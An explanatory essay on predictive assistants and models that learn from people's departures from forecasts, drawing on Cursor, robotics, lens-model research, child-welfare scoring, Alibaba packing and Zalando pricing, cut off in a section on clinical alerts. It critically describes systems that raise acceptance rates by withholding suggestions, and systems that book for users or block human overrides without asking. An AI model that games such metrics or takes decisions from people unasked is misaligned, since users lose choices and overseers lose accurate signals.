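# AI systems that learn from people's disagreement to predict and preempt their choices

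## How a system learns from disagreement and acts on its forecast

A predictive assistant is a computer system that forecasts what a person will decide and uses the forecast to help the person or act in their place. Some email programs file messages this way, and some code editors propose the next edit. These systems improve largely through cases where the person did not do what the system forecast. It stores those cases and trains on them, which makes later forecasts more accurate. Its forecasts may eventually become good enough that it acts without waiting for the person. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, defines the wider field as computing that infers a user's context, anticipates needs or risks, and starts an action at a suitable time. Lee sees the main difficulty as deciding whether, when and how to act, more than forecasting accurately.

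The idea dates back to at least 1993, when *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok) described a "mail clerk" and a "calendar manager" modelled on a human assistant who gradually learns an employer's habits.

The *principal* is the person or organisation that a system acts for and whose decisions it should follow. A *departure* is any case where a person decides something other than what the system predicted or proposed, whether by override, refusal, edit or correction, though these can differ greatly in content. The *residual* is the set of departures that remain after the system has made its best prediction. *Preempting* means acting on a predicted choice before the person has made it, or removing the occasion for it.

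### The loop

The loop started with the calendar manager predicting what the user would do. It stored past situations, each paired with the user's action. When a meeting invitation arrived, the program found the few stored situations most like it and scored the actions the user had taken in them. Features that had tracked the user's past choices counted for more. The program also computed its confidence in the prediction, which was high when those situations closely matched the new one and the user had acted the same way in them.

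After the user decided what to do, the program compared that decision with its suggestion. If the user had ignored the suggestion and done something else, the program could add the user's action to its memory as the right answer for that situation, without anyone having to write a rule or give a reason.

Coco, a current desktop assistant, runs much the same cycle. Shao, Bian and colleagues built it to watch the screen and predict whether the user would welcome help at that moment (*Deep Personalization*, 2026). Coco counts engaging with a suggestion as agreement and dismissing it as disagreement. After a dismissal, the model that made the wrong prediction writes a revised one, which becomes training data. Over a week of use by ten people, Coco's F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the assistant catches the moments when help is welcome and avoids the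 others. The score is a proxy, because the study could count a missed need only when the user explicitly asked for help.

Shao and colleagues warn that a system trained only on reactions to its own suggestions, such as dismissals, may make fewer and fewer suggestions, which would leave it with fewer reactions to learn from. So Coco also reviews periods when it offered nothing, looking for signs that the user was stuck, was repeating an operation or had turned to an AI tool.

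Retraining comes in two main forms, and some systems mix them. One is training on examples, which teaches the program to copy what the person did. Developers give the program many examples, each pairing a situation with the person's action in it. The program assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that the recorded action gets a higher probability. Robotics researchers call this behavioural cloning.

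Developers can give departures extra weight by making those pairs count more than others in training. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, did this with robot arms that inserted gears and packed coffee pods while an operator watched and took over when something went wrong. Takeovers were a small part of the data, but the researchers gave them half of the total training weight. If takeovers are 10% of the data, for example, each one counts five times. The researchers gave zero weight to the two seconds or so of robot movement before each takeover, reasoning that the robot had already gone wrong by then. In the two simulated tasks, performance was best when takeovers had half the weight and worse when they had more or less. Over three rounds of deploying and retraining, the robots succeeded more often alone and the operator's share of the movements shrank, which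 was one of the two stated goals. Each task had a single operator, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill and nervousness.

The scheme also assumes that corrections are good examples. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions in robot manipulation and found them suboptimal, so a robot trained on them at five times the normal weight may also learn their flaws.

Training on rewards means scoring a program's outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely, without giving the program an answer to copy. In the version for language models that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model writes completions, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights in small steps.

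*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives an example from the code editor Cursor, whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next action. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which equals *p* − 0.25. So a model that maximises the score makes a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%, without anyone having to program that threshold.

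The choice of score therefore matters. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company first tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company then added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

Finally, someone has to decide how confident the system must be before it acts. Maes and Kozierok's agent used two thresholds, which the user set separately for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent made a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without prior approval and kept a record for the user to inspect. The user could set higher thresholds for actions that were hard to reverse.

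Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out where such bars should sit. In simplified notation, let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *g* what a wanted action gains over doing nothing, and *l* what an unwanted one loses. Acting beats doing nothing when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = *l* / (*l* + *g*).

If an unwanted booking does a traveller nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should be at least 90% sure before it books. If the harm and benefit are equal, 50% is enough. (Cursor's scores use the same formula, with *l* = 0.25 and *g* = 0.75.) The assistant can also ask first. A needless question usually does less harm than a wrong action, but it wastes a little time when the action would have been right. The assistant should therefore ask when the probability is in a middle range, do nothing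 when it is lower, and act when it is higher. The thresholds also vary with circumstances, because an unwanted action does more harm the more deeply the user is concentrating on something else, and the system should then be surer before it acts.

All of this assumes that *l* and *g* are known. In Horvitz's system, a scheduling helper for Microsoft Outlook, the user could set the values or the thresholds directly. At Cursor, the company chose the scores.

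### Four uses of an expected disagreement

Suppose a travel assistant is about to propose a 6 a.m. flight, but its model of the traveller predicts that they will refuse and choose the 9 a.m. flight instead. The assistant can propose the 9 a.m. flight, propose nothing, book the 9 a.m. flight as if the traveller had already chosen it, or ask the traveller. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the options for proactive systems in general into staying silent, asking, assisting and acting.

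Changing the proposal seems the gentlest of these. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a hidden draft, predict the user's reply, and revise until the predicted reply sounded satisfied or the model ran out of allowed revisions. The user sees only the final draft, which saves them the effort of objecting to earlier ones but also denies them the chance. The method combines both kinds of training, using users' replies as examples and the outcome of the conversation as the reward. On a collaborative maths task, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for a version of reward training without this method. Another language model played the user throughout.

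An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by making better suggestions or by withholding those it expects users to reject, and the rate alone doesn't show which it did. Cursor's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from fewer rejections. Fewer unwanted suggestions help a programmer who is trying to concentrate, but the acceptance rate would look equally good if the missing suggestions had been useful ones that programmers were wrong to reject. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulated setting for evaluating assistants, makes the same rate, accepted plans divided by proposed plans, an explicit objective alongside the user's success.

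*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes a program that estimates how likely a particular expert is to accept advice that contradicts their own judgement, and gives no advice when the estimate is below 50%. The rationale is that considering contradictory advice takes an expert time and effort, and an expert who gets too much of it may stop listening. In tests with simulated humans, the method beat comparable ones on a measure that combined the accuracy of decisions with that effort. However, an expert who is wrong and unlikely to accept correction will tend not to receive any.

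A system preempts a person in the full sense when it acts as if the person had already decided. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave a learned scheduler the operator's job of choosing when to correct a robot arm, how to correct it and when to hand control back. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, against 54.03% for a method that relies on an operator's corrections, and the success rate was 89.67%, against 83.67%. However, the scheduler learned from the results of the task and did not try to forecast what an operator would have done. That works for inserting a USB plug, where success can be checked without asking anyone, but only the traveller can judge whether a hotel booking is right. Tang and colleagues also insist that predicting a user's willingness does not replace permission, which a system must verify and may not infer from behaviour.

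When the system asks, the user still makes the decision. Zeng and colleagues recommend asking when only the user has the missing information, because using a guess to revise a forecast makes the system overconfident without making it right. Choosing what to ask about is difficult. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) includes a simple rule for using the AI's scores alone to predict how far a human's scores would differ, then sending people the points with the largest expected gap. The paper acknowledges that this rule will pick a point on which human and AI differ greatly even when neither opinion has any bearing on the outcome. Asking also can't resolve all uncertainty. *Vision* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in proactive assistants, notes that a person may have no fixed preference between two options, or may decide on grounds that the assistant cannot observe.

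### An invented traveller, counted over three rounds

In an invented example, the travel assistant's first round consists of 1,000 predictions about one traveller's choices of flights, seats, hotels and trains. It shows the traveller each prediction, and the traveller then chooses. The assistant gets 900 right, and the traveller departs from the other 100.

The company that runs the assistant retrains it, giving the departures half of the training weight, so each departure counts nine times as much as each agreement. In the second round, of 1,000 new choices, the departures fall to 50, so the company lets the assistant book without asking wherever its confidence is high.

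Suppose the assistant is confident enough to book without asking in 900 of the next 1,000 choices, and another retraining has halved its errors again, to 25. Most of those errors should be among the 100 low-confidence choices where it still asks, so we can assume 20 there and 5 among the 900 bookings.

| Round | Choices the traveller makes | Choices the assistant books alone | Departures on record | Departures if the traveller had made every choice |
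|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | 20 | 25 |

By the third round the traveller decides 100 things in every 1,000, a drop of nine tenths, while the assistant's accuracy has risen only from 90% to 97.5%. Most of that drop has little to do with learning. The company could have let the assistant book its 900 most confident predictions straight after the first round, which would have left the traveller with the same 100 choices and more wrong bookings. The traveller lost the other 900 choices because the company decided to stop asking, a decision that better accuracy made easier to defend. The five wrong bookings enter the record only if the traveller notices them and complains.

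On these numbers, 895 of the 900 bookings are ones the traveller would have made anyway, and many travellers would accept that arrangement. Whether it is a good one depends partly on whether the 100 departures came from slips, passing moods, or reasons the assistant could not observe, which the table does not show. It also depends on what the traveller lost, if anything, when the assistant made 895 correctly predicted choices without them, and on whether the departures had a better use than making future ones rarer. The table leaves these out too.

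## What a person's departure from a prediction may contain

For one of the invented traveller's 100 departures from prediction, the assistant's log might show that it predicted the 9 a.m. flight and the traveller booked the noon train. The entry would be the same whatever led the traveller to take the train, and a program that learns by copying past choices would treat it the same way. But the choice could have at least five different causes, and a system can learn to predict some of them much better than others.

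### One log entry, five explanations

The traveller may have tapped the wrong row, which is a *slip*. One test is to show the traveller the booking again soon afterwards and see whether they reverse it. People also slip in their judgements. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) lists boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the reasons why a clinician who sees the same case twice may judge it differently. With more data, the assistant could learn that this traveller slips more often late at night. If slips are random, though, it can't learn which way the next one will go, and nobody would want it to copy a slip by booking the wrong train. A choice made in a passing mood is harder to classify, but if the traveller is still happy with the train the next morning, it probably wasn't a slip.

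Or perhaps the traveller has an ear infection and a doctor has advised against flying this week. That is *a fact the system lacked*. The test is to give the assistant the fact and see whether its forecast switches to the train. Another thousand bookings won't help if none of them mentions ears. In spreadsheet terms, the assistant needs a new column, and more rows are no substitute. (Researchers who study warehouse packing separate departures of this kind from those where the program's instruction was too complicated to follow.)

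Suppose instead that the traveller always takes the train when the journey is under four hours, but the assistant has seen only two such trips. The departure then reflects *a stable preference the assistant had not learned*. This becomes clear over the next few short trips, when the traveller departs from the forecast in the same direction each time. The assistant needs more data of the same kind, so predicting, recording and retraining works best here.

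*A changed preference* can look similar for a while. If the traveller decided last month to stop flying short distances, the assistant's older data were accurate when it collected them but now mislead it. Developers can check for this by training one forecaster on the whole record and another on recent choices only. If the second does better on new trips, the traveller's preferences have probably changed. Data from after the change can help predict later choices, but the traveller's earlier history may contain no sign of the first departure from the prediction. Other people's histories might, since many people change how they travel after having a child, for example.

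The last possibility is *a decision formed only in the act of deciding*. The traveller had no view about this trip until they compared the two options, thought about what they wanted from the day, and settled on the train. An hour earlier, they did not know which they would choose. One can test for this by asking the traveller beforehand what they expect to choose and how sure they are, checking that they learned nothing relevant in the meantime, and asking afterwards whether they stand by the choice. Someone who was undecided before, learned nothing new and is committed afterwards seems to have formed their view while deciding. This is the weakest of the five tests, because nobody can list every fact the traveller might have learned in that hour.

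More data can still give odds for such a decision. If 70% of similar travellers take the train, 70% is a reasonable forecast. Better data could bring it close to 100% only if the traveller's deliberation follows from things that someone could have observed before it began, and booking data can't show whether it does. Even a forecast that always came true would not describe a preference the traveller already had.

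Running these checks on every departure would take more of the traveller's attention than the assistant saves. Psychologists have a less demanding method that works on many judgements at once, provided that each one later turns out right or wrong.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s that people see the thing they are judging only through *cues*, as if through a lens. An admissions officer, for example, can't see how well an applicant will do at university, but can see test scores and school marks. Both the applicant's later grades and the officer's rating depend on those cues to some extent.

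A researcher can therefore fit two formulas to the same cues, each of them a weighted sum. One predicts the students' grades, and is the best model of the outcome that a weighted sum of these cues can provide. The other predicts the officer's ratings. It is a *model of the judge*, meaning a statistical model fitted to a person's past judgements and then used in that person's place. The lens model equation, which the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker put in this form in 1964, connects the two:

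rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every symbol except the square roots is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define them as follows:

- rₐ, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the actual outcomes.
- Rₑ, *environmental predictability*, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
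- Rₛ, *response consistency*, is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the model of the judge.
- G, *matching*, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome does.
- C, the *residual correlation*, is the correlation between what the two formulas leave over. It measures how far a person's departures from their own model track what the best model of the outcome also misses.

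The equation comes from splitting both outcomes and judgements, each scaled to have a variance of 1, into a prediction and a residual. Ordinary regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with either formula's predictions. So when one multiplies outcomes by judgements and takes the average, the products of a prediction and a residual average to zero, leaving only prediction times prediction and residual times residual. The predictions have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ and a correlation of G, which gives the first term. The residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²) and a correlation of C, which gives the second.

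The model of the judge applies the judge's own weights with perfect consistency, so its correlation with the outcomes is G · Rₑ. If Rₑ and Rₛ are both 0.8 and G is 0.9, the model's correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If C is also 0, the officer's departures from the model are pure noise, and the officer's correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. A program that learned only from the officer's ratings, and never saw any grades, would then predict grades better than the officer.

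Now suppose the officer also reads the application essays, which are not among the cues, and learns something from them. Both square roots are 0.6, so the second term is 0.36 · C. At C = 0.5 it adds 0.18, and the officer scores 0.756 and beats the model. The officer overtakes the model at C = 0.4, because 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144, which is exactly the gap between 0.72 and 0.576. In general, the judge does better than the model when

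C > G · Rₑ · (1 − Rₛ) / [√(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)].

Between 0 and 0.4, the officer loses to the model while still knowing something it does not. At C = 0.3 the officer scores 0.684. Someone who kept the model's prediction and added the officer's departures to it, at a reduced weight, could reach about 0.74, which is better than either alone. So a company that compared only the officer and the model would choose the model and throw away useful information. (Choosing that reduced weight takes data on outcomes, and several methods now exist for putting expert disagreement to use.)

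C doesn't correspond to any single one of the five explanations. Random slips lower Rₛ and add nothing to C on average. A fact the model lacked can raise C if it bears on the outcome. C can also rise when the judge combines the model's cues in a way that a weighted sum can't express, such as treating low marks as a bad sign only when test scores are low too. A more flexible program with enough data could learn to combine cues this way, so a positive C doesn't prove that a judge has private information.

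### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Goldberg wanted to improve experts' predictions in places without good records of outcomes, such as a suicide prevention centre that rarely learns what became of its callers. In such places, a model of the expert might at least remove the expert's random error. Goldberg thought that where good records do exist, a formula fitted to them should replace the expert.

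Goldberg still needed known outcomes to test the idea, so he used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's scores on a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist's ratings with a set of 11 weights, then compared both the psychologist and the model with the patients' actual diagnoses. Most of the psychologists (86%) were less accurate than their own models. This was still true of 72% when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, so the models' advantage didn't come only from fitting the cases they were tested on.

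The gains were small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better than either, at 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the random error that a model of one judge removes, and it keeps whatever valid insights the judges share that the weighted sum misses. C was 0.08 for the typical psychologist and 0.13 for the average.

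Even so, Goldberg endorsed Dudycha and Naylor's 1966 conclusion that once researchers have captured a person's strategy, the human should be "removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy". A predictive assistant does something close to this when it stops asking the user.

In 1971, Robyn Dawes applied bootstrapping, which replaces judges with models of themselves, to a graduate admissions committee. (The statistical method called bootstrapping is unrelated.) *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) gives figures for that study in which the model's correlation with the faculty's later ratings of students was 0.06 higher than the committee's. Colin Camerer reviewed such studies in 1981 and concluded that bootstrapping works well across many kinds of judgement.

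In a later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes presented evidence that weighted sums beat intuition even when someone picks the weights by intuition or makes them all equal. If equal weights also work, a model of a judge may succeed mainly because it is consistent, so its success is weak evidence that it has captured the judge's expertise.

The standard objection to all this comes from Paul Meehl, who was also the leading advocate of formulas over clinical intuition. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* gives a version in which a formula puts a person's chance of going to the cinema at 90%. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg, which the formula doesn't take into account, can safely overrule it. Among the five explanations, the broken leg is an example of a fact the system lacked.

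Meehl did not mean this as a general licence to overrule formulas, because he thought psychologists rarely have facts as clear as a broken leg, which is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Suppose one person in a hundred has a broken leg. Overruling the formula only for those people improves accuracy by at most one percentage point, and an observer who often mistakes other facts for broken legs can easily lose more than that.

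### How large C turns out to be

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 task environments (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgements. They found a mean C of 0.05 and a median of 0. Models of judges had a mean correlation of 0.64 with the outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth concluded that removing a judge's inconsistency usually improves accuracy, even though it also removes whatever the judge knew that the model could not express.

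The average for C is low partly because many laboratory papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as 0. That was reasonable, because the experimenters had generated the outcomes from the cues they showed people, plus noise. But it also means that such experiments cannot include broken-leg cases. Mean C was 0.13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. It was also higher for experts than for novices. The last column of this table applies the break-even formula above to each group's average figures, so it is only a rough guide.

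| Judges | Environments | Mean C | Judge's correlation with outcome | Model's correlation with outcome | C at which the judge would overtake the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 | about 0.35 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.67 | about 0.39 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 | about 0.23 |

The experts come much closer to break-even than the novices. On Karelaia and Hogarth's own measure, replacing an expert with a model gained only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.11 for a novice. The calculation also slightly favours the models because it uses formulas fitted to past cases. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can properly test these formulas.

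Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which judges received feedback or could practise, reasoning that people outside laboratories seldom get feedback on their accuracy. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks. The model did better than the judge in 42 of them, and the average gain across all tasks was 0.07. The gain was 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.12 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis includes some of the same studies, so the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

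Other corrections favour the models. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, adjusted 31 studies with 49 tasks for measurement error and similar flaws, which increased the models' advantage. With such adjustments, Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain at 0.23, and the difference between experts and novices no longer followed a clear pattern. They found no clear evidence that expertise matters.

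The meta-analyses are fairly strong evidence that a model of a novice will usually beat the novice. The evidence for replacing experts is weaker, and it isn't an argument against keeping their departures as an extra source of information. Almost all of these models were weighted sums, and a modern system that learns complicated patterns from the same cues might capture some of what appears here as C.

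### A test for information the program lacks

C mixes private facts with clever use of shared ones. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that separates the two. The test starts by assuming that an expert adds nothing to the recorded facts. If so, the expert's decisions should be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts. If Y is the outcome, Ŷ the expert's decision and X the recorded facts, this means that Y and Ŷ are independent given X.

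They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The test works like this:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts, or as close as possible.
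2. Count the doctors' errors in these pairs. An error here means admitting a patient who turned out not to need it, or sending home one who did. Patients needed admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions and leave their outcomes alone. Then count the errors again.
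4. Repeat the coin-tossing 1,000 times, and see how often the shuffled decisions contain as few errors as the real ones.

Two patients might have the same nine values, but the doctors admit one, who then needs an urgent procedure, and send home the other, who is fine. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If the doctors' decisions depended only on the nine values and chance, pairs like this should be about as common as pairs where swapping would correct two errors.

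Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on nine facts, and tested the effect of swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. For 956 pairs the swap made no difference, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the other 44 swaps, 42 added errors and 2 removed them. When the decisions were shuffled within pairs, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand did as well as the doctors. No formula based on those nine facts, however complicated, could have told the patients in a pair apart.

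Yet the doctors were right only 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed only about 2% of the patients who needed admission, compared with about 1% for the doctors. Someone who compared only accuracy might have relied on the score alone and lost whatever the doctors had noticed. Alur and colleagues suggest this may have included the use of blood thinners, which the score leaves out. These drugs can make bleeding worse, and a doctor can ask about them.

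The test does not measure how useful the doctors' information is, and it covers only the nine facts. A program that also knew about blood thinners might close the gap. The doctors' decision may also influence the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to get an urgent procedure than the same patient at home, which would make the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that they counted readmissions among patients sent home. This reduces the problem, but their method still assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome and does not correct for any effect it has.

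### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study how people respond to predictions that are wrong for a known reason. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The program marked a case for mandatory investigation if the predicted risk that the child would be taken into care was high enough, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

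For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and the program used them to calculate scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been, so they could compare families whose displayed scores were similar but whose correct scores differed. Workers who simply followed the displayed scores would have treated these families alike.

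Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported their judgment. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, and the pattern was clear only among the highest scores. They investigated 66% of all cases the program had marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. So they resisted the mistaken labels somewhat more often but still followed most of them.

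De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to information was a main reason for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could open the records the program had misread. They had also learned the job before the program existed, and the researchers leave open whether workers who started later would do as well.

In many of the useful departures here, the workers probably knew a fact that the system lacked only because of a bug. Retraining the program on their decisions would have been a poor remedy, because the zeros hid the difference between families with no history and families whose history was missing. The program could at best have learned to raise the estimated risk for both. Fixing the queries dealt with the cause. Investigating the overrides might have led an engineer to the bug, which could have stayed hidden if the engineer had only tried to make overrides rarer.

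The evidence is limited because the study examined past decisions and measured them mainly against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. Whether a family received services depended on another official's judgement. The study shows that these workers often noticed when the score was wrong, but gives less direct evidence that they protected more children.

### When there is no outcome to check against

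Each of these methods compares the person's decision with something else: a diagnosis, a student's later grades, what happened to a bleeding patient over the next 30 days, or a corrected score. There is less to compare with the traveller's choice of the noon train. If they needed to arrive by three o'clock, the timetable can show whether they chose well. But if the question was whether they would rather spend the morning at home, their choice may itself determine the answer, even if choosing for oneself has no value of its own.

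The lens model equation shows what goes wrong if one uses the choice itself as the outcome. The two formulas become the same formula, so G is 1 and Rₑ equals Rₛ. The two sets of residuals are also the same, so C is 1. The equation then reduces to

rₐ = Rₛ² + (1 − Rₛ²) = 1.

Rₛ scores the model of the traveller only on how well it imitates them, so the traveller's choice always counts as correct, even when they tap the wrong row. A departure from the prediction counts equally against the model whether it comes from a slip, an ear infection or a change of heart, so the equation can no longer separate information from noise.

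A company can look for a substitute outcome, such as whether the traveller cancels the booking, complains, or gives the trip a high rating the next day. Some of these would reveal an obvious mistake, but each is another judgement by the same traveller, who may be tired, know something the company doesn't, or have changed their mind since booking.

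## Predicting overrides in warehouses, shops and hospitals

Work in warehouses, shops and hospitals is easier to judge than a traveller's choice of train, because someone can time a packer, count a shop's profit or look up what a blood test showed. Organisations in all three settings have tried programs that forecast overrides, or how well an override will turn out, and then act before the person does.

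### Packing boxes at Alibaba

In warehouses run by the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, a program tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to minimize empty space. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that these departures slowed packing.

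Some departures were improvements. In an *information deviation*, the packer has a better solution because they know something the program doesn't, such as that a bag of rice bulges beyond its listed measurements. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. A plan that fills 98% of a box may be correct on paper but take several attempts with real objects, so the packer uses a bigger box.

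The researchers' new algorithm first uses data on past packages to estimate how likely a packer is to switch to a larger box. For packages where a switch is likely, which the researchers call "targeted packages," it adjusts the instruction before any packer sees it.

Alibaba tested the algorithm from 27 August to 9 September 2018, on 782,360 packages and 757 packers, with each order assigned at random to the old algorithm or the new one. Among targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. (A summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues of the same experiment gives 30.1% and 24.5% for departures, which is almost the same drop.)

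The forecast was good at finding packages that packers were likely to move to a larger box. Under the old algorithm, packers switched boxes for three in ten of the targeted packages, about five times the overall rate of departures. But they did not switch for the other seven in ten, so the new algorithm must have changed many instructions that packers would have followed. It also prevented only about one switch in five.

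The drop in packing time is more convincing than the drop in switches to larger boxes. A program can reduce switches by prescribing larger boxes in the first place, and the extra cardboard would cost as much as before. But packing time doesn't depend on whether the packer agrees with the program, so the drop shows that the new instructions were quicker to carry out as well as easier to accept. The saving applies only to targeted packages, so the gain across a whole warehouse was smaller than 4.5%.

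### Blocking managers' prices at Zalando

Alibaba changed its instructions to suit the packers. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested what would happen if it blocked people from changing its algorithm's prices.

Every week, Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, using a forecast of demand at 15 possible discounts. Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on these changes, which then accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

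In the first experiment, the researchers forecast how well each override would do rather than whether managers would make one, since the managers had already proposed their changes. They compared the profit margin they expected at the manager's price with the margin they expected at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. They then selected the worse half, because blocking those overrides seemed least likely to hurt the business.

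That left about 32,900 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the managers' changes in a random half of the product groups and allowed them in the other half. The managers didn't know about the experiment and kept proposing prices. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, and increased profit by 237%.

The profit figure is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers split these products into two groups by the predicted quality of the override, one group would have made a profit at the managers' prices and the other a loss. The total profit was therefore probably small, so even a modest gain would be a large percentage. Fifteen days is also a short time in fashion. Managers sometimes cut prices because too much stock is building up. A coat that doesn't sell this month may need a deeper discount next month, and the experiment would have missed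 that.

Still, a plausible reason many of these overrides did badly is that managers set the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm can choose a different one for each. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so managers can hardly set discounts country by country. When Zalando blocked managers' changes, prices varied more between countries.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups, whatever its predicted quality. Among the products that managers had wanted to reprice, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the overrides, by predicted margin, reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

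So some overrides were worth keeping, and the forecast helped identify them. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good ones worked because managers can go beyond the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. If the predicted margin is also higher at the manager's price, the limit probably held the algorithm back.

This explanation also points to a weakness in the filter, which is best at recognising good overrides that the company's own forecasts already support. If a manager notices a new trend that isn't in the data yet, the filter may rank their override low for that reason and block it, even though such overrides add the most to what the company knows. The low-ranked overrides in the experiments were poor on average, but some may have been good.

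A company can also model how someone sets prices and still leave the decision to them. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, much as Goldberg had modelled psychologists, and showed salespeople their own model's price as they worked. Profit rose in a field experiment, even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information. The salespeople could still use that information because the models only recommended prices.

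### Hiding alerts that clinicians would ignore

Hospital record systems interrupt clinicians with alerts about allergies, drug interactions, repeated tests and overdue vaccines. Clinicians dismiss most of them. Hospitals worry about *alert fatigue*, in which people see so many pointless alerts that they stop paying attention to the important ones. One remedy is to predict which alerts a clinician will dismiss and hide those alerts.

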